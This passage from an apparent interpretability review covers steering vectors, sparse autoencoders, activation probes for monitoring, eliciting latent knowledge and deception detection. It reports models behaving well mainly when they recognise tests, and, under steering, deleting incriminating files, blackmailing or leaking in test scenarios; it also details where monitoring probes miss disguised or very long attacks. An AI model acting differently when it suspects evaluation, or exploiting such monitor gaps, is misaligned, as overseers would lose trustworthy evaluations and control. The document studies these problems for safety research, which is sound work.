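An autoencoder offers thousands of writing directions, each with a label. If the labels named variables that the model computes with, one might expect these directions to steer unusually well. The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) compares them with other methods. A judge model gives each steered text 0, 1 or 2 points each for containing the target concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero. In the original comparison, autoencoders did worse than simple baselines, and prompting the model to include the concept worked much better than steering.

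Jørgensen and Hansen thought poor labels were partly to blame. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and rarely elsewhere. They kept the best matches among features that also seemed likely to influence the output, and tuned the steering strength for each. With these features, steering the language model Gemma 2 came close to the benchmark's result for *LoRA*, a method that trains a small add-on to a model's weights. Prompting still worked better, although Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the model's makers had trained it to follow instructions. Their pipeline also needs labelled examples of every concept, which removes much of the autoencoder's original appeal.

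Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested the link between interpretability and steering more directly. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability with the same kind of automated score as Heap and colleagues, and steering with the AxBench score. They then checked whether, in each pair of autoencoders, the more interpretable one also steered better. The rank correlation was about 0.30, which means that, ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

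Many features hardly affect the output, so Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's predictions for the next word. This improved steering scores by about 52% on average over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation between steering scores and interpretability fell to roughly zero. The correlation may have fallen partly because this selection left smaller differences in steering scores between autoencoders for interpretability to predict.

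These results are evidence against using readability to choose steering vectors. They provide less evidence about the model's own ontology, because the interpretability score measures only how well people's words predict what activates a feature. The "John" neuron in the previous section had a clear effect on the output that a description of its inputs did not capture.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

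Steering was part of the safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. One test used 100 artificial *honeypots*, scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave, often with little apparent risk of being caught. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but over 80% of the time it said that the scenario looked like a test. The improvement might therefore have come from recognizing tests rather than from better behavior in general.

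For its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic collected 14 vectors that it suspected of supporting the model's recognition that it is being tested. Ten were autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, one of which contrasted an AI undergoing testing with an AI having a conversation with a user. Subtracting any one of the 14 from the model's activations at every token made the model mention tests less often. Some of the subtractions also made it misbehave. The highest rates were 8–9% of the scenarios, and most of the others were 1–5% or zero.

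In one scenario, the model could delete incriminating files before a compliance scan. It normally refused without mentioning a test, but it deleted the files after the team subtracted the vector for testing versus conversation. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model's behaviour may depend on recognising a test even when it doesn't say so, but added that subtracting the vector might simply have impaired its reasoning.

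The 8–9% figure is the highest among many vectors, at strengths chosen to make the effects as visible as possible, so it does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, subtracting the vectors raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. In a test about financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero. An earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 reacted much more strongly to the same treatment, which suggests that later training had improved the model in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. Anthropic concluded that test recognition explained part of the model's good behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later used the case to argue for its own shift from complete reverse-engineering to practical tasks.

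### What the control vectors rule out

To check whether any change of that size would make the model misbehave, Anthropic subtracted ten randomly chosen autoencoder features, scaled to the same length as the others. The model mentioned tests somewhat less often but never misbehaved in the honeypots. In 2026 Anthropic ran a similar experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, using longer automated audits. Subtracting three awareness vectors moderately increased misbehaviour, especially cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model, while subtracting random vectors had smaller or non-significant effects.

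A harder control uses a vector with a clear meaning unrelated to tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this on GLM-5, a model with public weights, in a scenario where the model can resort to blackmail. Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that one control vector came from two sentences about placing a book on the top or the bottom shelf. It changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector for test awareness did. Steering towards "bottom shelf" typically led to blackmail, while steering towards "top shelf" prevented it and often made the model say it was in a test. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments had probably revealed real behaviour that depends on recognising tests.

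Random vectors can have large effects too. *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes a vector for Qwen3.6-27B made from prompts saying that a script would grade the answer and prompts saying that a person would. Steering towards the script made the model more violent and manipulative in tests. A commenter noticed that the prompts differed in two ways, because the script checked whether answers were correct while the person judged their overall quality. The commenter separated the two differences, removed what they had in common, and compared them with a random vector of the same length as the original. The table gives the share of runs in which the model committed murder or leaked information in simulated scenarios, first with the vector subtracted and then with it added:

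| Vector | Murder | Leaking |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% → 84% | 34% → 92% |
| Script or person only | 32% → 74% | 82% → 90% |
| Correctness or quality only | 22% → 92% | 38% → 92% |
| Random | 54% → 36% | 94% → 48% |

For murder, each half of the contrast has a large effect on its own, so the name "automated grading" covers at least two things that matter. For leaking, the random vector moves the rate by 46 percentage points, close to the original's 58.

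"Being tested" may also be too coarse a category. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* finds that Qwen3-32B complies with requests more often when its reasoning treats them as tests of its abilities than when it treats them as tests of its limits, by 24 to 46 percentage points depending on the steering method. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* splits the usual direction for test awareness into one part for recognising the situation and another for choosing how to act. Subtracting a vector that mixes the two could make a model misbehave even if it still recognised the test.

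This matters because Anthropic was using steering as a measurement. A company that only wants a model to stop mentioning tests can use any vector that does so without causing other damage. But to learn how the model would act if it believed the situation was real, the company needs a vector that changes this belief and leaves the model's ethical dispositions alone. Anthropic acknowledged that its vectors might change both, but thought this unlikely because neither the prompts nor the features' labels referred to good or bad conduct. The bookshelf vector weakens that argument, since its sentences didn't mention conduct either.

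If a model uses the same representation for suspecting a test and for suspecting a user, subtracting the vector would also remove a defence that the model would have had in real use. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which Anthropic raises this possibility for a later model, saying that noticing a test may simply be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse.

Researchers can test a vector more convincingly when they know in advance how the change in belief should affect the model's behavior. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to write type hints in Python code during evaluation but not in deployment. Type hints are optional notes about what kind of data a variable holds. A vector made from the model before this training made the trained model act as if it were deployed. Type hints have nothing to do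 with ethics, so a general loss of scruples can't explain the result. This is good evidence that such a vector can affect how a model classifies its situation, although it doesn't show that the vector affects nothing else.

The Sonnet case therefore doesn't require a complete ontology, but it does require more than a vector that changes the result. The 14 vectors came from different sources, and none had to be the unique direction for "this is a test". Their agreement makes it more likely that test recognition explains the result. Anthropic's random features rule out the simplest alternative explanation, but the bookshelf result shows why researchers should also try a range of unrelated contrasts.

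### The dispute over dormant pathways

A vector may also work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda raised this problem in 2023 for interventions on *subspaces*, which replace only the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions.

This can happen in a small network that takes a number x and sets three hidden units to (x, 0, x). Its output is the third unit plus twice the second, which equals x. The first unit contains x but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third unit passes x to the output.

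On input 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1). If we replace their component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the corresponding component from a run on 5, the hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the network had received 5. The intervention leaves the third unit unchanged. It produces the new output by using information from the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second, which is normally zero. The result nevertheless makes the chosen direction appear to be where the network stores the number.

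Makelov and colleagues called this an *interpretability illusion* and reported examples in real language models. In 2024 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed the kind of method being criticised, replied that the definition was too broad because it also counted intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attributed the examples in language models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions. On this view, a subspace is an adequate explanation if it lets people predict and control a model's behaviour.

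Wu's argument is stronger for steering alone. Adding 1 to the dormant unit reliably raises the output by 2, and a person who wants a higher output has no reason to care that the network never does this by itself. Makelov's objection matters when someone uses the intervention to draw conclusions about how the network normally works. A monitor attached to the dormant unit would read zero whatever the input. Similarly, a vector that makes a model misbehave through a dormant route shows what the model can do under that intervention, but not why it normally behaves well.

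### Retargeting the search

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a much more ambitious intervention in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Suppose that an advanced AI contains a general search process, which takes in a goal and looks for plans to achieve it. The AI would use this process for many subproblems with different goals, so the goal should be easy to swap. Suppose also that the AI has learned a concept of something people want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. People could then find that concept and the search's goal input, and connect the two. Wentworth calls this "retargeting the search". Nobody would have to define human intentions in code, because the AI would already have a concept of them.

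A steering vector only changes the activations by a fixed amount, and the rest of the model still uses everything else it has learned. A search, by contrast, looks for whichever available plan raises its target the most, including plans unlike any of the examples people used to find the concept.

The two overlapping features from earlier show the difference between nudging a model and giving a search a target. Let the first, (1, 0), stand for "the user gets what they intended" and the second, (0.6, 0.8), for "the user says they are satisfied". The vector (1, 0) works well as a nudge, since it adds the first feature and none of the second. But if a search scores plans by how far their activations lie along (1, 0), each plan gets x₁ + 0.6x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two features. Suppose the same effort can raise the first feature by 1 or the second by 3. Giving the user what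 they intended then scores 1, while getting them to say they are satisfied scores 1.8. The search will put all its effort into the second, and a more powerful search will do so more effectively.

The reading direction (1, −0.75) would fix this example, because praise would add nothing to the score. But a researcher has to know both features' directions to find it. Each further feature that overlaps with the target needs another correction, and if a layer holds more features than it has entries, a weighted sum generally can't cancel all of them at once. The remaining overlap may cause little trouble in ordinary use, because only a few features are active at a time. But a strong search would select the rare plans in which the unwanted features contribute most.

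Wentworth proposed aiming the AI's search at the concept the AI itself relies on, in a form the search can already take as a goal, rather than at a contrastive steering vector. Such a concept would probably hold up better as a search target than a direction fitted to a few hundred prompts, and the model's own ontology matters a great deal for this use. The proposal works only if the AI has a concept close to the human one and a search process that people can separate from the rest of the network. If the AI has several overlapping concepts of what a user intends, used by different circuits, people also have to know which one to choose.

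Even the right concept might not be safe to maximise. An AI could learn "what the user intends" well enough to predict people in familiar situations but still misapply it in situations no one has encountered. An accurate description of the AI's ontology would reproduce this error. A weaker search would depend less on how the concept applies to extreme cases, because it would stop at plans closer to those on which people had tested the concept.

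## Does monitoring for known dangers require the model's own concepts?

A monitor has to do less than a search target, because it only has to recognise a danger that people have already described. Suppose a company wants to detect when users ask its model for help with a cyberattack. Its staff decide what counts as such a request, label some prompts as attacks and others as harmless, and train a probe on the activations the model produces while processing them. They then test the probe on new labelled prompts and count the harmless prompts it flags (*false positives*) and the attacks it misses (*false negatives*). People supply the category, the labels and the tolerated error rates, so the company can tell whether the monitor works without referring to the model's concepts.

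Monitoring is the strongest case for using a description that is useful but may not match the model's own concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) advises care about what researchers conclude from the presence of information in a network. A probe may pick up something the network never uses, which would undermine a claim about how the network works but needn't harm a monitor. For example, Olah's probe for red works perfectly on a layer that, by Olah's account, has no "red" feature.

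### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has put probes that detect cyberattack requests into public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which used prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Detecting these requests is hard because they look much like ordinary questions about security and programming. The probes read activations from a middle layer of the model and combine the results from each token into one score for the whole prompt.

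The team compared monitors by a weighted average of their error rates. Flagging an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as missing an attack, and 25 times as much as flagging a harmless question about security. These weights express how the company wants to treat its users, and nothing inside Gemini could have settled them. The table compares the probe that the team selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a monitor:

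| Prompts | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, short | flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary, very long | flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Attacks, short | missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks, very long | missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| All tests, weighted | both | 2.6% | 2.0% |

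The probe and Gemini both did worse on prompts rewritten to disguise an attack. The probe missed 42% of these and Gemini missed 21%. But the probe takes less than a ten-thousandth as much compute to run, because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. Using Gemini only for the 8% of prompts where the probe's output was least certain, and the probe for the rest, led to fewer weighted errors than using either alone, although the error bars are wide.

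Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 different seeds and kept the one that did best on a separate validation set. When an autoencoder's features change with the seed, that suggests its dictionary may not be the model's own. But a team that needs a monitor can use the best probe without working out which of the 100 matches the model's own concept.

The most dramatic failure in these tests had little to do with concepts. An *attention probe*, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks inside very long prompts, which were absent from its training data. A simpler probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the long attacks. To see why averaging fails, suppose each of the 100 tokens in an attack scores 10, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags a prompt whose average is above 0. With 100 other tokens, the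 average is 4.5. With 900,000 other tokens, about the length of the prompts in these tests, the average is almost −1, so the probe misses the attack even though the attack tokens score as highly as before. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed only 3% of the long attacks, although its training data contained no long prompts.

### Monitoring a vaguer category

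McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for a broader category of conversations, those in which a model's answer could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. This was a research study on Llama 3.3 70B, not a deployed system. They trained probes on examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets, most of them written by people. The probes scored a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one more than 91% of the time.

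If high-stakes conversations are rare, most of the probe's alarms would be false. When the best probe's threshold was set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes. Out of a million conversations, the probe would flag 430 of the 1,000 high-stakes ones and about 10,000 low-stakes ones, so only 4% of its alarms would be real. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter for checks that need more compute. A probe takes about a millionth as much compute to run as the larger language-model monitors.

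GPT-4o also labelled the data, so the probe may have learned GPT-4o's idea of high stakes. The team checked samples by hand and mostly agreed with the labels. Training the probe did not require finding out whether Llama has a concept of high stakes. But the probe's mistakes show that it had at least partly learned something other than high stakes. For example, it flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the team removed the word "emergency".

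### The prediction about autoencoder probes

A probe that relied on better features might not make such mistakes. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea with sparse autoencoders. A plain probe can use any direction in the activations, including ones that separate the training examples for irrelevant reasons. The team expected that a probe restricted to a few autoencoder features would have to rely on the concepts that matter, and so would work better on unfamiliar prompts.

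The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. According to the team's post, the training set had about 4,000 prompts. The test set for unfamiliar prompts had 3,850 from other collections, including *jailbreaks* (attempts to get round a model's refusals) that the training set lacked. Some were harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as those that quoted a harmful request and asked only for it to be rewritten in capital letters.

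The plain probe was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used between 2 and 50 autoencoder features were almost perfect on familiar prompts but did less well than the plain probe on unfamiliar ones. The gap was small with five or more features, but the team had predicted the opposite result. Training the autoencoders further on conversations narrowed the gap without closing it.

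The autoencoders did help reveal flaws in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and similar differences before the comparison, which presumably improved the plain probe too.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got a similar result from 113 classification tasks. For each task they chose the best of several ordinary methods, then found that adding autoencoder probes to the choices gave no advantage, even under conditions chosen to be hard for ordinary probes. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of the same project, shows how easily a weak comparison can make autoencoder probes look better than they are. The share of tasks on which they won rose from 2.2% to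 19.6% when they could use every token instead of only the last, but fell to 8.7% once an ordinary probe could also use every token.

Some results favour autoencoder features. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, then tested them on prompts translated into other languages or re-encoded. Classifiers using autoencoder features ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one 96% of the time, compared with 90% for those using raw activations, but raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that autoencoder probes for personal data, trained on synthetic text, generalised to real text much better than other probes did. Autoencoder features can therefore help a monitor, but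 a team has to compare them with a well-designed plain probe on its own task.

DeepMind's negative result has several possible explanations. The autoencoder may have failed to learn a concept that the model does have. Or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the plain probe works by mixing many others. A commenter on the post suggested that the model might have a slightly different concept, "schmarmful intent", that nearly always agrees with the human one. An autoencoder that found it would have described the model correctly, but a monitor built on it would make errors wherever the two concepts differ. Someone who wanted to predict whether the model will refuse a request would need to know about schmarmful intent. A company that has already decided which requests it wants to catch needs its own category. (Probes for lying are a harder case, because whether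 a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes.)

Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not have performed best. He thinks the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few concepts from a sensible ontology, which isn't specific to autoencoders. The DeepMind team also became less confident in its original argument. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether Gemma has an ontology of its own, but it does show that a very good monitor doesn't need an autoencoder's account of that ontology.

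### "Red square" or "red" and "square"?

One commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post conceded that raw neurons also contain every feature in some mixture, but still saw a big difference between knowing which human concepts a model represents, even without knowing in what form, and not knowing them at all. The commenter also called it moot whether a model represents "red square" as one concept or "red" and "square" separately, since everything red in the coloured-shapes example is either a red square or a red circle.

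For a monitor, the commenter's argument works as long as red squares and red circles really are the only red things. Suppose that red objects are dangerous and that the network codes colour and shape separately, with an entry for each colour and each shape that is 1 if present and 0 if not. A "red square" detector adds the entries for red and square and flags anything above 1.5. A "red circle" detector does the same with red and circle, while a "red" detector reads only the red entry and flags anything above 0.5:

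| Object | "Red square" score | "Red circle" score | "Red" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Blue square | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red triangle (never seen before) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the four familiar objects, the "red square" and "red circle" detectors together flag exactly what the "red" detector flags. But both miss the red triangle, which the "red" detector catches. Lowering their thresholds enough to catch it would also flag harmless objects, because the "red square" detector scores the red triangle the same as a harmless blue square, and the "red circle" detector scores it the same as a harmless blue circle.

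The "red" detector succeeds here because the network uses the same entry for red whatever the shape. If the network instead had one entry for each combination of color and shape, a red triangle would activate its own entry. A "red" detector built by adding the entries for red squares and red circles would then score 0 on the triangle. So matching the model's variables can matter under distribution shift, even when several detectors agree on every example collected. But a detector that matches a real variable of the model can still raise false alarms, as the "red" detector would if only red squares were dangerous.

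A plain probe can often find the right variable without anyone identifying it. For example, a red square and a blue square differ only in colour, so training a probe to label them differently pushes it towards colour. The harmless security questions in DeepMind's training data serve a similar purpose, since they use the vocabulary of attacks without the harmful intent.

New combinations are harder to handle when features overlap. For example, suppose an activation has two entries and three possible features, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.8, −0.6), where A is the danger. In training, A appears only with B, which gives (1, 1), and the harmless examples contain B with C, which gives (−0.8, 0.4). A probe that adds three times the first entry to the second scores these examples 4 and −2, and flags anything above 1. No linear probe would separate them by a wider margin. But when A first appears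 with C, the activation is (0.2, −0.6), which scores 0, so the probe misses the danger. Someone who knew all three directions could work out that the activation is A + C, provided that at most two features occur at once and never in negative amounts.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with simulated activations whose true features they knew. Ordinary probes and autoencoders both failed on combinations of features left out of training. A third method was given the true feature directions and searched, separately for each activation, for the few features that could have produced it. It recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale tested. When given the directions an autoencoder had learned, the same method did little better than the autoencoder, because many of those directions were badly wrong. The experiment therefore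 shows what a monitor could gain from the model's true features, but also that autoencoders didn't find those features even where they existed. The simulated activations were built from a single correct set of feature directions, which a real model may not have.

### Retraining and held-out tests

When a probe misses red triangles, the usual remedy is to label some and retrain it. Since no threshold on the "red square" score separates red triangles from blue squares, the probe has to change its weights and rely more on colour. When Kramár and colleagues trained their attention probe on long prompts, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 88% to 1.3%, although training cost 22 times as much. McKenzie and colleagues found that a probe can improve with as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where it will be used.

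A team can look for such failures before release by holding back whole kinds of input from training. Testing a detector trained on squares and circles on triangles will show that it fails, even if the tester doesn't know how the network represents colour. In DeepMind's tests for Gemini, for example, the harmless short prompts used to set the thresholds had nothing to do with coding, while those in the final test were all about coding. The team found the weakness on long prompts because it had tested for it. A held-out test can't reveal problems with kinds of input that nobody thought to include. Monitors can also become less reliable when a model is optimised against them.

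Sometimes a team knows what is wrong with a model but has no examples that would correct it. Marks describes a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and was trained on data in which gender and profession go together. If the classifier's features are readable, a person can remove those related to gender, even without labelled examples that separate gender from profession. Marks thinks much of interpretability's value lies in cases like this. Another researcher doubted that such cases would arise often if people put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability. Deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, which Marks accepts as a sign that the task was easier than it had seemed. Even to remove gender features, a person needs only features that separate gender from profession well enough to choose between them. Marks doubts that exhaustive,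 highly accurate interpretability would be much more useful than a vague and approximate kind.

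## Does detecting deception require knowing what the model itself believes?

A company can decide for itself what counts as a request for help with a cyberattack. It can't decide in the same way what counts as a lie by its model, because that depends on what the model believes. If a model says that a bridge is safe, there are four possibilities:

| | The model believes the bridge is safe | The model believes the bridge is unsafe |
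|---|---|---|
| The bridge is safe | true and honest | true but dishonest |
| The bridge is unsafe | honest mistake | false and dishonest |

An engineer can tell which row applies by inspecting the bridge, but a deception detector has to identify which column applies, so its output is a claim about the model's own states.

Deception usually also involves an aim. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define *strategic deception* as systematically trying to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. A novelist who writes a liar's lines has no such aim, but a salesman can mislead a customer using only true statements. Chatbots that flatter their users can also leave them with false beliefs, but developers can measure flattery from a chatbot's behavior and train against it. A detector that reads a model's internals would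 be most valuable when the model understands how its developers test it, because such a model could behave well only in those tests.

### The diamond in the vault

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, posed a more general problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*. The main example in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is an AI that operates the locks and sensors of a vault containing a diamond. For each plan the AI considers, a part called the *predictor* works out what the vault's camera will show. The AI then carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people.

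Some of these plans protect the diamond, but others let a robber take it while the camera still shows a diamond. To predict the camera's image correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is really there.

To make this possible, researchers could add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. They would train it on cases that people can judge with confidence. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's state into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person who saw the plan and the video would believe, and gives that as its answer. Asked whether the diamond is still in the vault, they would answer as follows:

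| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | a diamond | yes | yes |
| A robber takes it openly | an empty pedestal | no | no |
| A robber takes it and fakes the picture badly | an obvious fake | no | no |
| A robber takes it and fakes the picture perfectly | a diamond | no | yes |

The last case can't appear in training with a correct label, because nobody watching could tell that the answer is no. If it appears with the wrong label, it favours the human simulator. Suppose perfect fakes fooled the labellers on 10 of 1,000 videos. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, and the direct translator matches only 990.

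One remedy is to have the person who carried out the tampering label the examples, because they know what happened even when an observer would not. A reporter that simulates the observer then gets some answers wrong. But Christiano and colleagues reply that training might instead produce a reporter that simulates a more thorough human, who checks for every trick a person could have thought of. This reporter fails only when the AI uses a trick that people don't understand, such as an unfamiliar physical effect that corrupts a memory chip. AI assistants could teach people about some of these effects, but a reporter could still fail on tricks that people can't learn to understand even with that help.

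Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a human would consider compatible with the video. Its answers would then depend on the predictor's state without revealing what that state represents.

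The direct translator also needs to translate the predictor's ontology into a human one. A person might think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The predictor might instead represent what is at each point (x, y, z) in space. Translation is easy in this case, because the reporter only has to find the diamond's position and check which human category it falls into. But the most accurate predictor might have no variables that correspond so simply to diamonds or robbers. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

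Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, gave part of this argument a mathematical form. They call an answer *truthful* if it is true, and *honest* if the agent considers it at least as probable as any other answer. If the question is about the value of Y, the answer y is honest when

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations) for every alternative y′

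where P is the agent's own probability. They show that an agent which is capable enough and has enough information is truthful whenever it is honest, so one might hope to make an agent honest by rewarding true answers. But suppose that the people giving feedback make no mistakes in training and would make some elsewhere. If the training method has no preference among equally capable agents, it may then produce an agent that simulates the feedback instead of an honest one. If the people do make mistakes in training, and the agent can learn the pattern, every fully capable agent will be a simulator.

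The result for perfect feedback shows that training can go wrong, but not how likely this is. Interpretability could still help, since a method that examines an agent's internals can treat two agents differently even if they behave identically in training. However, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Without this assumption, it isn't clear what would be an honest answer to a question about something for which the agent has no variable.

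### What counts as a belief?

Researchers who look inside a model for its beliefs need some way of recognising one. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024):

- *Accuracy*: the internal state usually matches the facts on matters that the model can be expected to know.
- *Coherence*: its values for related statements fit together. If it gives "the diamond is in the vault" a probability of 0.9, it should give "the diamond is not in the vault" about 0.1.
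- *Uniformity*: it represents truth in the same way across subjects, so that a method for reading it on geography also works on chemistry.
- *Use*: the model relies on it when producing its output.

A probe can easily meet the first condition without meeting the others. In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann found that existing probes for truth often failed on statements containing "not". The condition of use excludes information that a probe can extract but the network doesn't use.

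Even all four conditions may not distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator. A model trained on human writing probably represents what people believe as well as what is true. Its representation of human opinion is accurate on questions that people can answer, is about as coherent as people are, and covers many subjects, and the model uses it to predict what people will write. Researchers can partly test for this by checking whether the representation matches the facts or the common error on popular misconceptions. But a representation of what a well-informed person would believe would also pass that test.

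In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers proposes the more ambitious goal of interpreting AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*, such as believing, wanting or doubting that something is the case. A central challenge is what he calls *thought logging*, keeping a record of a system's relevant attitudes over time. A list of active features isn't enough for this. If "diamond", "vault" and "missing" are all active, a deception detector still has to determine whether the model believes that the diamond is missing, is considering the possibility, or is predicting that a guard will say so.

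Smith and colleagues adopt a view associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour. If people know what an agent wants and does, they can often infer what it believes. This works quite well for animals, whose basic drives are easy to guess. It is harder for language models, because their goals are uncertain and, in an ordinary conversation, their only actions are the statements being checked for deception. The method may also leave the content of a belief partly open. For example, a person who says "I left my keycard at home" may not have a definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

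On this view, a system can have a belief without any internal variable that stands for it. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just a huge table of stored responses. Some of the responses might look like strategic deception, but a probe would find nothing in the table that distinguishes them from the rest. A chess program is a more realistic example. Its search may often lead it to play a certain kind of attack, even if no part of the program represents that kind of attack. An opponent could learn to expect the attack, but a probe for it might fail.

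A deception probe depends on the empirical assumption that something in the activations reliably changes when the model deceives. That something could be a cause of the deception or a side effect, such as a feature that responds to any false statement. The assumption is weaker than the claim that the model has a single ontology, but it could still be wrong, or hold only for some kinds of lie.

### How well deception probes work

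Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested the assumption in 2025. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes their method. They combined simple factual statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive, cut the last five words off each statement, and trained a linear probe on the activations at the five tokens before the cut. To classify a response, they averaged the probe's scores over the whole response and compared the average with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses.

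In a role-playing test, the probe reportedly caught 96% of deceptive responses at this threshold. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute could reproduce that figure only by following the original code where it differed from the published method. The code pooled the tokens of all ordinary responses and set the threshold to flag 1% of those tokens, instead of 1% of responses. This can make the threshold too low if short responses tend to score high, because they contribute few tokens to the pool. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold as published, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary ones.

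Other tests show how much a probe's detection rate depends on its threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that use tools. Its falsification probe ranked a run with falsification above one without it about 98% of the time. But the probe caught only 56.8% of runs with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at one that flagged 1%.

According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), probes trained on pairs of instructions, as Apollo's was, often flag fiction and role play. These probes may partly detect the difference between factual and creative writing. A probe can also depend too much on the style of its training data, but this problem seems easier to fix. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes which did very well on clean tests became unreliable when the inputs changed. After training on more varied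 styles, they ranked deceptive responses above honest ones about 98% of the time, even in styles absent from the training data. As with the cyberattack monitors, better data improved the probes without first identifying the model's own concept.

### Which statements are lies?

All these scores are valid only if the test labels are right. Chughtai worked on Apollo's probe before writing with Smith and Nanda about how hard it is to label deception correctly.

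They point out that behaviour can mislead people without being strategic. A dog that whines at the door may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. One could test this by checking whether the dog changes its behaviour when its owner clearly doesn't believe it. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be following a reflex, without aiming to make them believe anything. A detector that doesn't flag this may be working correctly.

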